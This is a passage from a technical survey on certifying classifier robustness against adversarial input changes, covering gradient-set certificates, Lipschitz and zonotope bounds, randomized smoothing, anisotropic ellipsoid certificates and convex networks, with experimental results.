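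ERDALT is designed to make g·δ ≤ 0 for each change δ that the attacker can make, where g is again a gradient of the "harmless" score minus the "malware" score. If this holds for each change, it also holds for any sequence of them. The condition covers only the changes available to the attacker, so the coordinates of g need not all have the same sign. On EMBER, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted 96.0% of the attacks. Its guarantee requires a complete list of the attacker's possible changes, and a collection of past attacks cannot ensure that the list is complete.

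A hand-made list can be wrong too. Incer and colleagues treated a trusted signature as hard to obtain, so their detector can count one as evidence that a program is harmless. But Microsoft describes criminals who obtained trusted certificates by impersonating real businesses, then used them to sign malware. A variant of the ransomware LockerGoga also carried a trusted signature. The monotone models that Microsoft added to its Defender antivirus in late 2018 ignore certificates and all other signs of harmlessness. They catch less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both. By Microsoft's count, one of the monotone models protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model would have blocked.

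Herzog and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise malicious features. Monotonicity also doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting the training data.

### Attacks on a few pixels

A few-pixel attacker may change at most t pixels, but may set each of them to any value in its range. The set T of such changes is called an ℓ0 ball. It isn't convex, since the average of two changes in T can change more than t pixels. But g·δ has the same maximum over T as over the convex hull of T, for the same reason that D and its hull give the same certificate.

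Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) derived that hull exactly in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*. They measure each pixel's change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction, so moving a pixel from 0.9 to 1 counts as 1, and so does moving it from 0.9 to 0. A change belongs to the hull if and only if every pixel stays within its range and these fractions add up to at most t. The hull is therefore the intersection of a box and a stretched ℓ1 ball, and the stretching differs between the two directions for any pixel that isn't in the middle of its range.

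The largest rise of a linear function over this set is the sum of the t largest contributions that individual pixels can make, given each pixel's weight and room to move. Earlier researchers had used this rule for greyscale images with values from 0 to 1, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended it to colour images and arbitrary ranges. One of their examples is the function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ at the input (−0.3, 0, 0.65), where each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 and t = 2. The three coordinates can raise the function by at most 2.6, 3 and 2.45, so two of them can raise it by at most 5.6. They can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55, so two of them can lower it by at most 14.55. If we ignored directions and multiplied each weight's size by the coordinate's largest possible move, we would get 14.55 for the rise too, instead of 5.6.

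Both parts of the hull matter for the bound. The stretched ℓ1 ball alone would allow a fall of 2 × 11.55 = 23.1, because it lets one coordinate move twice as far as its range permits. The box alone would allow all three coordinates to move, for a fall of 15.95. Volume is a poor guide to the strength of the bound, just as it was for comparing certified regions. In high dimensions, the stretched ball has almost the same volume as the hull, yet in the experiments it gave much weaker bounds for t > 1. For t > 4 its bounds were weaker even than those of the box, whose volume is vastly larger.

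Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added their rule to GPUPoly, a program that verifies a network by enclosing each neuron between two linear functions of the input. The same rule would find the worst δ for each gradient g in D_i, although GPUPoly doesn't produce a gradient-set certificate. They first tried to verify images against changes to any single pixel. On one network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the program verified 94 of the 97 images that were truly robust. It verified none of 94 on another, and none on three networks for clothing images and colour photographs.

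The rule was more useful inside CoVerD, an exact verifier that splits the problem into many smaller ones, each with at most 200 changeable pixels. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks of robust images, the rule cut the running time by factors between 1.24 and 7.07, with a geometric mean of 3.16. But the original CoVerD already accounted for the range of each pixel because it used boxes. The speed-up therefore comes from limiting how many pixels change at once, and the experiments don't measure how much the asymmetric pixel ranges contribute.

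## How can the gradient set of a real network be found?

A monotone malware detector has gradients of known sign because its designers constrained the weights. For an ordinary network, we have to compute the gradient set from the weights, which usually takes too long to do exactly. Certification methods therefore use an outer approximation, a simpler set that contains every gradient the score difference h can have.

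### Why the set must not be too small

Since a larger gradient set never certifies more, an outer approximation gives a valid certificate, though perhaps a smaller one than necessary, while a set that leaves out an achievable gradient gives no guarantee. Suppose that h depends on one pixel, its slopes run from −1 to 2, and the gap is 1. Brightening the pixel by up to 0.5 is then safe. If we checked a thousand random inputs and never saw a slope above 1.2, we would certify brightening by up to 0.83, even though the prediction could change well before that.

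Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, measured this error on networks small enough for an exact calculation. The largest gradient norm among randomly chosen inputs was 42% too low for a network trained on handwritten digits and 33% too low for one trained on synthetic data. An error of 42% would make a Lipschitz radius 1.7 times as large as the true constant justifies. They also tested CLEVER, Weng and colleagues' method, which extrapolates from a sample using the statistics of extreme values. Its estimate was 37% too low on the digits and 28% too high on the synthetic data.

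Rounding errors can also make a bound too small. Zhou and colleagues point out that Jordan and Dimakis's exact method runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its output may be unsound even though its theory is sound. Their own program uses interval arithmetic of adjustable precision and always rounds outward.

### One gradient for each activation pattern

A ReLU unit has slope 1 when its input is positive (active) and slope 0 when its input is negative (inactive). As long as no unit switches between these states, the network is linear and has a single gradient. So a ReLU network has at most one gradient for each activation pattern (each combination of active and inactive units), and its gradient set is finite.

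With one hidden layer of n units, the score difference has the form

h(x) = c + Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x + b_j),

where w_j holds the weights into unit j and a_j is the weight out of it. Write v_j = a_j w_j. The gradient at x is the sum of the vectors v_j over the active units. In a deeper network, the gradient is a product of weight matrices, with the units' slopes multiplied in between each pair.

There are 2^n possible patterns, but some may never occur. With d inputs and no biases b_j, there are at most 2 Σ_{j=0}^{d−1} C(n−1, j) linear regions, where C(n−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n − 1. For 100 units, this bound is 200 regions with two inputs and about 3.8 trillion with ten. With 100 or more inputs, all 2^100 patterns (about 10^30) can occur. Listing the gradients is therefore feasible only for networks with very few units or inputs.

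### How hard is the exact answer?

We don't need the whole list if we can compute the support function some other way, but that is hard too. Earlier work had shown that computing a ReLU network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis proved that even rough approximation is hard for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. For any c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about N^(1−c), where N is the size of the network's description. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve.

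This result also applies to support functions. When the ℓ1 norm measures input changes, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of any gradient coordinate. This equals the largest value of ρ_D over the 2d directions that raise or lower only one input coordinate. If we could approximate ρ_D well in each of those directions, we could approximate the Lipschitz constant too. So in general ρ_D is hard to approximate even for changes to a single pixel.

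Convex networks divide the difficulty differently. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study networks with one hidden layer, no biases and output weights all equal to 1. Such a network is the support function of its own gradient set:

h(δ) = Σ_j max(0, w_j·δ) = ρ_D(δ).

We can find ρ_D(δ) by running the network once with δ as its input. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ρ_D over all δ of ℓ2 length 1, and deciding whether it reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. The best general exact algorithms take time n^O(d), where d is the number of inputs, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that, under a standard conjecture, no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent. Nor can any deterministic algorithm approximate the constant to within a factor of 1 + ε in time polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε, even if the running time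 may include an extra factor that depends only on d.

For these networks, testing whether a particular change lies in the gradient-set region is easy, but computing the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the region is hard.

### Boxes

The simplest enclosure is a box, like the one in the mean value form of interval arithmetic. It gives each gradient coordinate g_i its own range from l_i to u_i, and the worst case takes whichever end of each range raises h more:

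ρ_box(δ) = Σ_i max(l_iδ_i, u_iδ_i).

*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) gives an algorithm for finding these ranges in a network of any depth. The algorithm first bounds the input to every unit over the region of interest, which shows that some units are always active and others never are. Then it works backwards from the output. At each layer, the gradient is a sum over units, where each term is the product of the derivative of the output with respect to the unit, the unit's slope, and a weight.

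If the derivative can have only one sign, the sign of the whole term is known. For an upper bound on the sum, the algorithm gives a positive term the unit's largest slope and a negative term its smallest. With those slopes fixed, it can multiply the weight matrices on either side of the layer into one, which leaves a shallower network to bound. It repeats this until it reaches the input. The algorithm uses a cruder bound for terms of unknown sign.

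Like Zhou and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues then discard the signs to obtain a Lipschitz constant, replacing each range with the larger of |l_i| and |u_i|. Keeping l_i and u_i and using the formula for ρ_box would give a gradient-set certificate with almost no extra computation.

### Zonotopes

A box treats the gradient's coordinates as independent, but one unit switching on changes many coordinates at once. A zonotope keeps track of this. For one hidden layer, it is the set of all sums Σ_j λ_j v_j with each λ_j between 0 and 1. It contains every gradient, because a real activation pattern sets each λ_j to 0 or 1. We can maximize over each λ_j separately, so

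ρ(δ) = Σ_j max(0, v_j·δ).

Take three units with v₁ = (3, 0), v₂ = (−1, 0) and v₃ = (0, 1), and a gap of 1. The formula gives these limits:

| Direction | ρ per unit moved | Reach of zonotope certificate | Reach of best norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| left | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| down | 0 | unlimited | 1 |

Here the zonotope is a box because every v_j lies along an axis. The first gradient coordinate ranges from −1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1. In general the zonotope is smaller than the box around it. With v₁ = (1, 1) and v₂ = (1, −1), for example, the zonotope gives ρ(1, 1) = 2 + 0 = 2, but the box also contains the point (2, 1), so it gives 3.

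Whether the zonotope is exact depends on which patterns occur. Suppose the first two units in the table compute 3·max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₁). The slope along x₁ is 3 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, and the zonotope is exactly the convex hull of the gradients. The network 3·max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₁) has the same v₁ and v₂, but its two units always switch together, so its slope is either 0 or 2. The zonotope still contains slopes from −1 to 3, so it certifies a distance of only 1/3 to the right and 1 to the left, while the true gradients would certify 1/2 to the right and any distance to the left.

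In deeper networks, each layer needs its own approximation. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) encloses in a zonotope all the vectors that backpropagation can produce over a range of inputs. Backpropagation starts from a chosen weighting of the outputs. With weight 1 on a rival class, −1 on the winning class and 0 elsewhere, it returns the gradient of the score difference, which the class-difference mode needs. Jordan and Dimakis used the zonotope only to find the largest norm of any vector in it. They scaled the method to image generators for MNIST and CIFAR-10, including convolutional ones.

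### Every zonotope is a shifted symmetric set

A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, c = ½ Σ_j v_j. Measuring from the centre splits its support function into two parts:

ρ(δ) = c·δ + ½ Σ_j |v_j·δ|.

The second part is the same for δ and −δ, so all the asymmetry comes from c·δ, that is, from the zonotope's centre c being away from zero. In the table, c = (1, 0.5), so a unit step to the right gives 1 + 2 = 3 and a unit step to the left gives −1 + 2 = 1. If we subtracted c·x from h, the remaining function would have a symmetric enclosure, and a norm would bound it just as well.

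Boxes have the same property, since a box is a zonotope with its edges along the axes. The triangular gradient sets used earlier do not, so enclosing one in a box or zonotope loses some of its asymmetry. A general polytope could represent a triangle exactly, but Zhou and colleagues note that computing with boxes, zonotopes and polytopes gets slower as they become more accurate.

A third enclosure makes the shift explicit. Choose a reference gradient g, such as the gradient at x, and find a number M such that every gradient differs from g by at most M in the dual norm. The gradients then lie in a ball of radius M around g, and

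ρ(δ) = g·δ + M‖δ‖.

In the direction of a unit vector u, the certificate extends a distance r/(M + g·u) if the denominator is positive and is unlimited otherwise. For the ℓ2 norm in the plane, with M greater than the length of g, the certified region is an ellipse with the original input at one focus. If g has length 1, M is 1.5 and the gap r is 1, the ellipse extends 0.4 along g and 2 in the opposite direction. A certificate that used a single constant would need 2.5, the largest gradient norm in the ball, and would extend 0.4 in every direction.

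M is the Lipschitz constant of h(x) − g·x, so a tool for bounding Lipschitz constants could find it. But the tool would have to account for the partial cancellation between the two terms. If it bounded them separately and added the results, the resulting value for M would be at least as large as the bound for h alone, and the shift would not help.

### Gradients near the input

All these enclosures shrink if they only have to cover a convex neighbourhood P of x. In the zonotope formula, a unit that stays active throughout P contributes exactly v_j·δ, and a unit that stays inactive contributes nothing. Only the remaining units need max(0, v_j·δ). But the certificate then covers only the perturbations in Q that keep the input inside P, as Petrov and colleagues noted.

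A function of one variable illustrates the trade-off:

h(x) = −1 + max(0, x) + 4·max(0, x − 0.5).

At x = 0 the gap is 1. The slope is 0 for negative x, 1 from 0 to 0.5, and 5 after that, so the prediction changes when x passes 0.6. Using all three slopes certifies δ ≤ 0.2. If P runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the slopes are 0 and 1, so Q contains every δ ≤ 1, but P limits the certificate to changes between −0.5 and 0.5. Extending P slightly to the right adds the slope 5 and lowers the upper limit to 0.2. The certificate from all three slopes and the one from P = [−0.5, 0.5] are both valid, so together they certify every δ ≤ 0.5.

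Zhang and colleagues get more out of local bounds by using a series of growing balls around x. They do this with Lipschitz constants, but the argument also works for gradient sets. Let D(t) be the set of gradients within distance t‖δ‖ of x. The gradient at x + tδ belongs to D(t), so

h(x + δ) ≤ −r + ∫₀¹ ρ_{D(t)}(δ) dt.

For the function above, this allows a slope of 1 for the first 0.5 and a slope of 5 only after that, so the bound reaches zero at exactly 0.6, the true limit. Zhang and colleagues use a series of 30 balls, which covers the paths in all directions, so each path doesn't have to be bounded separately.

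### What the tools achieve

Exact calculation is possible for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis use a system of linear constraints to describe every input in a region, together with its activation pattern and gradient. Each unit has a variable that must be 0 or 1. A standard solver searches for the largest gradient norm under these constraints. Their program, LipMIP, can stop early and still return a valid upper bound. Letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values gives a faster but looser bound. If the solver maximized g·δ instead of the norm, the same constraints would give ρ_D(δ) exactly.

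The upper bounds were compared on two kinds of network. The digit networks distinguish ones from sevens and have three hidden layers of 20 units. Their bounds cover ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. The synthetic networks have ten inputs and 70 hidden units, and their bounds cover a cube with side length 1.

| Method | Time on digits | Excess on digits | Excess on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP (exact) | 69 s | 0% | 0% |
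| Fractional version | 0.2 s | 39% | 362% |
| FastLip (box) | 0.002 s | 63% | 388% |
| Product of layer constants | under 0.001 s | 213% | 997% |

RecurJac improves on an earlier box method, FastLip. On a CIFAR-10 network with ten layers of up to 2,048 units, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds per constant on one processor core, against 2.4 seconds for FastLip. In some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, RecurJac's constants were smaller by a factor of about 100, but the certified radii improved less. For four-layer digit networks trained against attacks of size 0.3, the average ℓ∞ radius against the runner-up class rose from 0.042 with FastLip to 0.074 with RecurJac.

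Several later tools bound derivatives by carrying ranges or zonotopes through automatic differentiation. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, compute boxes that bound the derivatives even at kinks, for fully connected and convolutional networks. They tested their tool, DeepJ, on rotation, contrast changes and added haze, each of which is controlled by very few numbers. With a single number, such as the angle of rotation, the box is a range of slopes, and its two ends give separate limits for clockwise and anticlockwise turns. Haze can only be added to a clear image, so only one end of its range matters.

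Switching from boxes to zonotopes can make the bounds far more precise. *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports Lipschitz bounds up to 11,850 times more precise than those of the best box-based tool. *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Qian and colleagues, 2023) reports a further gain in precision, up to a factor of 2,750 over an existing zonotope analysis, on its largest convolutional network. Both figures are best cases.

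Other methods compute only a norm bound. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) computes one by semidefinite programming, an optimization over matrices, and adds a test that can show the bound is exact. Because this calculation is too slow for networks with hundreds of ReLU units, the paper first constructs a smaller network that gives identical outputs near x. The gradients there are also identical, so this step could help with computing gradient sets too.

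Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split the matrix problem into one small problem per layer, so computing time grows in proportion to depth. At each layer, the bound so far limits how much each unit's input can vary within the region, which narrows the range of the unit's slope before the next step. They ran the method with a one-hour limit on random networks of up to 70 layers, but with only five inputs. On a random network with 30 layers of 128 units, the product of the layer constants was about 3 × 10^10, while their bound fell nearly to 0.0015 as the region shrank. No valid bound can be lower than this value, which is the norm of the gradient at the region's centre.

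They also tested a trained digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units. Across 20 test images, the local bounds gave an average certified ℓ2 radius 6.14 times as large as the product of the layer constants did.

### How asymmetric are real gradient sets?

Some classifiers' gradient sets have no asymmetry that could enlarge the certified region. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, whose score difference equals the distance to the decision boundary, negated on one side. The gradient of this difference has ℓ2 length 1 almost everywhere, so the Lipschitz radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is a plane, there is only one gradient, and Q is a half-space. For a spherical boundary, the gradient points directly away from the centre and so takes every direction. The hull of the gradients is therefore the unit ball, and Q is the same ball certified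 using the ℓ2 norm.

Using only nearby gradients makes the certificate somewhat asymmetric again, even for the sphere. Suppose the sphere has radius 3 and the input is 2 from its centre, so the gap is 1. Let P be the ball of radius 1.5 around the input. P doesn't contain the centre, and every gradient in it points within 49 degrees of the outward direction. The local certificate still extends only 1 in the outward direction, but it reaches the edge of P in every direction more than 97 degrees from outward.

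The zonotope formula suggests that a wide network's certificate will reach about equally far in opposite directions when all units are undecided, but may reach much farther in one than the other when few are. Take a direction δ, and suppose that 1,000 undecided units each have v_j·δ equal to 1 or −1, with random signs. The positive terms might add up to 516 and the negative ones to −484, so that ρ(δ) = 516 and ρ(−δ) = 484, a difference of less than 7%. Now suppose that near the input only 50 of the units are undecided, half with each sign, and that the units that stay active add up to 22, a typical total for 475 random signs. Then ρ(δ) = 22 + 25 = 47 and ρ(−δ) = −22 + 25 = 3, so the certificate reaches about 16 times as far along −δ as along δ, provided it stays inside P.

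Trained weights aren't random, and some directions are far from typical. If the vectors v_j are linearly independent, which requires at least as many inputs as units, there is a direction δ in which every v_j·δ is negative. In that direction ρ is zero and the certificate is unlimited. But a loose enclosure tends to hide asymmetry. Slopes between 1 and 3 all have the same sign, but if a tool can only place them between −7 and 11, the two limits differ in magnitude by a factor of about 1.6.

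These papers on bounding gradients don't directly measure how asymmetric a trained network's gradient set is. The closest result is from Zhang and colleagues, who looked for regions where the gradient can't vanish. They trained digit classifiers with 2 to 10 layers and 20 units per hidden layer, then bounded the gradient of the score for "1" around 500 images of that digit. For each image, they found the largest radius within which at least one gradient coordinate keeps the same sign. Within that radius, the convex hull of the gradients excludes zero, so it can't be symmetric about zero. A symmetric hull would contain both a gradient and its opposite, and therefore their midpoint, which is zero.

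For the two-layer network, this held over the whole input space, and the average radius shrank as depth increased. Part of the shrinkage may come from looser bounds in deeper networks. The networks used leaky ReLUs, whose slope is 0.3 instead of 0 when inactive. With ordinary ReLUs, a box covering the whole input space would normally contain zero, because the method would have to allow for every unit being inactive.

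The experiment shows that asymmetry exists but not how large it is, and it covers only a single score, whereas a certificate needs score differences. RecurJac already computes l_i and u_i. Comparing u_i with −l_i for a score difference would show, for each pixel, how much further RecurJac's box certifies in one direction than in the other.

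## How do other certificates with unusual regions compare?

Several other certification methods also produce regions that aren't balls, and some of their authors call the results asymmetric. That word has three meanings in this literature:

- A region can be centrally asymmetric, so that it contains some change δ without containing −δ. Gradient sets can give such regions.
- A region can be anisotropic, so that it reaches further along some axes than along others. The ellipsoids from ANCER are anisotropic but centrally symmetric.
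- A guarantee can cover one class only. The method then certifies inputs that the classifier labels as malware, say, and offers nothing for inputs that it labels as harmless.

### Gaussian smoothing gives a ball of gradients

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with the average of its answers on noisy copies of the input. Let f(x) be 1 if the original classifier gives x a certain label and 0 otherwise. The smoothed score is g(x) = E[f(x + ε)], the probability that a copy with random noise ε gets that label. The function f jumps between 0 and 1, but Gaussian noise makes g smooth.

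If the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, g rises along a unit vector u at the rate

u·∇g(x) = E[(u·ε) f(x + ε)]/σ².

For a function f with values between −1 and 1, this rate is largest when f is 1 wherever u·ε is positive and −1 wherever u·ε is negative. The rate is then the mean of |u·ε| divided by σ², which equals √(2/(πσ²)), or about 0.8/σ. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) proves this bound for σ = 1, and *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) derives it for any σ.

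Petrov and colleagues use √(2/π) as the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a smoothed classifier with σ = 1. This value is exact for the difference between two scores, which can range from −1 to 1, but twice as large as necessary for a single score between 0 and 1. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives the smaller constant, 1/√(2π).

Gaussian noise of this kind has the same distribution in every direction, so the smoothed classifier g has the same maximum rate of change along each u, though the worst-case f differs. If we know nothing about the original classifier, the possible gradients of g therefore fill a ball, and the gradient-set certificate is the same as the ℓ2 certificate. The smoothed gradients of a particular classifier may fill only part of the ball, perhaps asymmetrically. But finding that part would require analyzing the network's weights, and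 researchers like smoothing because it works without such an analysis.

The standard radius is somewhat larger than this constant gives. Salman and colleagues also showed that the gradient must be shorter where the smoothed score is close to 0 or 1. For σ = 1 its length can reach 0.40 where the score is 0.5, but only 0.18 where the score is 0.9. Using this information gives the radius

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

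where p_A and p_B are the two highest smoothed scores, and a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. If p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 1, the radius is 1.28, while the constant for the score difference gives 1.00.

For a large network, the program has to estimate the smoothed scores by sampling. It counts the labels on many noisy copies of the input and computes a lower confidence bound for p_A, so that the certificate is false with probability at most α. Hong and colleagues use 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, which are common choices. With that α, a test set of 10,000 images could have ten false certificates on average. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, and bounding p_B by 1 − p_A then gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

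Estimating p_B separately can give a larger radius, but it requires confidence bounds that hold for all the classes at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that some earlier papers divided α among these bounds incorrectly, so their certificates lacked the stated confidence. Dividing α by the number of classes is valid, but it makes the bounds looser than necessary when there are many classes, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet. Delattre and colleagues tighten the bounds by grouping unlikely classes and testing each group as one class.

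### Ellipsoids fitted to each input

ANCER, the method of Eiras and colleagues, uses a separate noise level σ_j for each coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its σ_j turns the noise back into the ordinary kind, so the certified ball in the rescaled coordinates is an ellipsoid in the original ones:

√(Σ_j δ_j²/σ_j²) ≤ ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Adding more noise to a coordinate stretches the ellipsoid along that axis, but it can also obscure the image and reduce p_A. ANCER tries to balance these effects for each image in 100 optimization steps, starting from the best single noise level.

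ANCER searches for the ellipsoid with the largest proxy radius whose shortest semi-axis is at least as long as the radius of the best ball. Such an ellipsoid contains the ball, so volume only has to measure how much the ellipsoid adds, which avoids much of the trouble with volume described earlier. ANCER solves a relaxed version of this problem, so its ellipsoid usually contains the ball but isn't guaranteed to.

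The table gives certified robust accuracy for networks trained on noisy images. The radius is that of the largest ball inside the certified region.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Same noise for all images | Best ball for each image | ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 51% | 62% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 27% | 39% | 53% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 41% | 46% | 62% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 24% | 42% |

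A ball inside an ellipsoid can be larger than the best ball because changing the noise changes the smoothed classifier, and the new classifier may have a wider gap. The average proxy radius on ImageNet also rose, from 1.234 for the best ball to 1.981 for ANCER.

The gain isn't universal. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with another method, MACER, accuracy at radius 1 fell from 40% to 34%. When Eiras and colleagues used stretched ℓ1 balls on ImageNet, the average proxy radius rose from 0.729 to 1.513, but the ordinary radius rose only from 0.729 to 0.730, so the guarantee against an attacker with an ℓ1 budget barely improved.

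When noise is fitted to each input, the ellipsoid at x applies only to the classifier smoothed with the noise chosen for x. If an attacker submits x + δ, the program fits new noise to x + δ, and the resulting classifier may return a different label.

Eiras and colleagues solve this by storing every certified input with its region and label. A later input that falls inside a stored region gets the stored label. If a new region overlaps a stored one that has a different label, the program must shrink the new region or abstain, and the published results count every such overlap as an abstention. Searching the stored regions takes longer as more inputs arrive, and the answers can depend on the order of arrival.

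ANCER's ellipsoids have axes parallel to the coordinate axes, so they can't be stretched along a safe direction that changes many pixels together. *RANCER* (Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) lets the ellipsoids rotate. It takes the axis directions from the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the network's loss at the input, and fits the lengths as ANCER does.

On CIFAR-10, RANCER certified 48% of images at radius 0.5, and ANCER certified 43% in the same experiment. But Eiras and colleagues had reported 77% for ANCER at that radius, using networks trained at several noise levels. The experiment therefore suggests that rotation helps in one setting, but it doesn't show an improvement on ANCER's best results.

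Rotation also requires more time and memory. RANCER took 19.1 seconds per image, 2.5 times as long as ANCER. It must also store a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix for each image, which takes about 38 megabytes at four bytes per number. A matrix for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 colour values would take about 90 gigabytes, and Rumezhak and colleagues report no ImageNet results.

### Does "asymmetric" noise give an asymmetric region?

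Hong and colleagues extend stretched noise to other distributions and norms in their 2025 work on "universal asymmetric randomization". Their theorem shows that if a smoothing certificate has radius R for ordinary noise, stretching the noise by an invertible matrix Σ changes the certified region to ‖Σ⁻¹δ‖_p ≤ R. This region is a norm ball, so it is centrally symmetric even though the method is called asymmetric.

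A nonzero mean μ doesn't change this, because adding noise with mean μ is the same as shifting the input by μ and then adding zero-mean noise. The shift gives a different smoothed classifier, perhaps with a larger p_A, but that classifier's region is still centred on x.

In the most accurate version, two small networks generate the mean and the noise level of every pixel from the image. This version certified 77% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 radius 1, compared with 53% for ANCER, and 65% at radius 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. The 182.6% improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative gain from 23% to 65%. On ImageNet, it did worse than ANCER at radius 1 (58% against 62%) but better at radius 3 (43% against 32%).

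These results need a caveat that ANCER's don't. Hong and colleagues generate the noise distribution from the clean image and keep it fixed for all changed versions of that image. A deployed classifier receives only the changed image, so it would generate a different distribution, and the certificate wouldn't apply to its answer. Hong and colleagues reply that smoothing certificates always concern a particular clean input. That is true, but when all inputs share one noise distribution, the certified classifier is also the one that classifies the changed image. When the distribution is generated from each image, this is no longer guaranteed without a memory.

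Their other two versions use the same noise for every image, which avoids the problem, but they gain much less at a given radius. A pattern learned from the whole dataset gave a modest improvement, and a hand-designed pattern with less noise near the centre of the image reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Smoothing can produce a centrally asymmetric region if the noise is asymmetric. Take a two-class classifier with one input coordinate, and add noise with density e^(−t) for t ≥ 0, which only raises the input. The winning class's smoothed score g then satisfies g′(x) = g(x) − f(x), where f is its score before smoothing. Since f lies between 0 and 1, a smoothed score of p can fall at a rate of at most 1 − p as x increases, and at most p as x decreases. A smoothed score of 0.9 is therefore guaranteed to stay at 0.5 or above for increases of up to ln 5, or 1.61, but only for decreases of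 up to ln 1.8, or 0.59.

A single gradient set for all inputs would not capture this asymmetry, because the slopes across all values of p range symmetrically from −1 to 1. The certificate has to account for how the possible slopes depend on the current score.

### One gradient is enough for a convex score

The feature-convex networks of Pfrommer and colleagues certify only one class, called the sensitive class, such as malware. Let F be the sensitive class's score minus the other class's score, so that the network predicts the sensitive class where F is positive. In the simplest version F is a convex function of the input, which means that its graph never goes below any of its tangent planes:

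F(x + δ) ≥ F(x) + ∇F(x)·δ for every δ.

The prediction therefore stays the same whenever −∇F(x)·δ ≤ F(x). In the earlier notation, h = −F and the gap r is F(x), so the condition is s·δ ≤ r for the single gradient s = ∇h(x). The certified region is a half-space, no matter how many other gradients the network has elsewhere.

A gradient-set certificate would have to allow for all those other gradients, because the set doesn't include where they occur. Convexity provides some of that information. In the earlier example with three gradients and the "min" function, the gradient set certified only a triangle, although no input change could alter the prediction. Here −h is convex, and x lies at a kink where any weighted average of the three gradients gives a valid tangent plane. One such average is zero, and the resulting plane certifies every input change.

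The tangent plane gives no guarantee for the other class, because it limits how far F can fall but not how far it can rise. Convexity also restricts what the network can learn, since the inputs it assigns to the non-sensitive class must form a convex set. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that some convex network separates all the cats from all the dogs in CIFAR-10's training images, but the one they trained classified only 73.4% of those images correctly.

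To make the networks more flexible, they first apply a fixed feature map φ. For cats and dogs, φ(x) lists each colour value's distance from the average colour, both with and without its sign. The score is then F(φ(x)), where F is convex but the whole function need not be. They reduce the half-space to a ball with radius

F(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ)·‖∇F(φ(x))‖⋆),

where Lip(φ) is the Lipschitz constant of φ.

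This step discards most of the region. Without a feature map, we can test a particular δ against the half-space with just a dot product. With a feature map, we can compute φ(x + δ) and test that. Either test would keep the central asymmetry that the published radii lose and, unlike a monotone detector's guarantee, would cover removals as well as additions.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the networks on two similar handwritten digits, two kinds of shirt, cats and dogs, and one family of malware. The networks' ℓ1 radii matched or exceeded those of the other methods on all four tasks, and on malware they were about 100 times as large as those from smoothing. Each input value in the malware task represents one byte, so an ℓ1 radius of r covers arbitrary changes to r bytes. An attacker can easily exceed that limit, for example by reordering unrelated instructions. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii were comparable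 to those of specialized methods but not the best.

Certification takes one forward and one backward pass. Certifying a cat or dog image took 0.0018 seconds, compared with about 5.8 seconds for smoothing, and certifying a malware file took 0.003 seconds, compared with about 112.

### Bounding the outputs directly

Other methods bound the score difference h directly instead of using gradients. They start with a set P of input changes and try to prove that h stays at or below zero for every change in P.

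Abstract interpretation uses boxes, zonotopes or other simple sets to enclose the values each layer can produce over P. Linear relaxation bounds each ReLU between two linear functions and combines these bounds into a linear upper bound on h. Exact solvers encode the network as a logical formula or as constraints with 0-or-1 variables. Given enough time, they either find a change in P that alters the label or prove that there is none.

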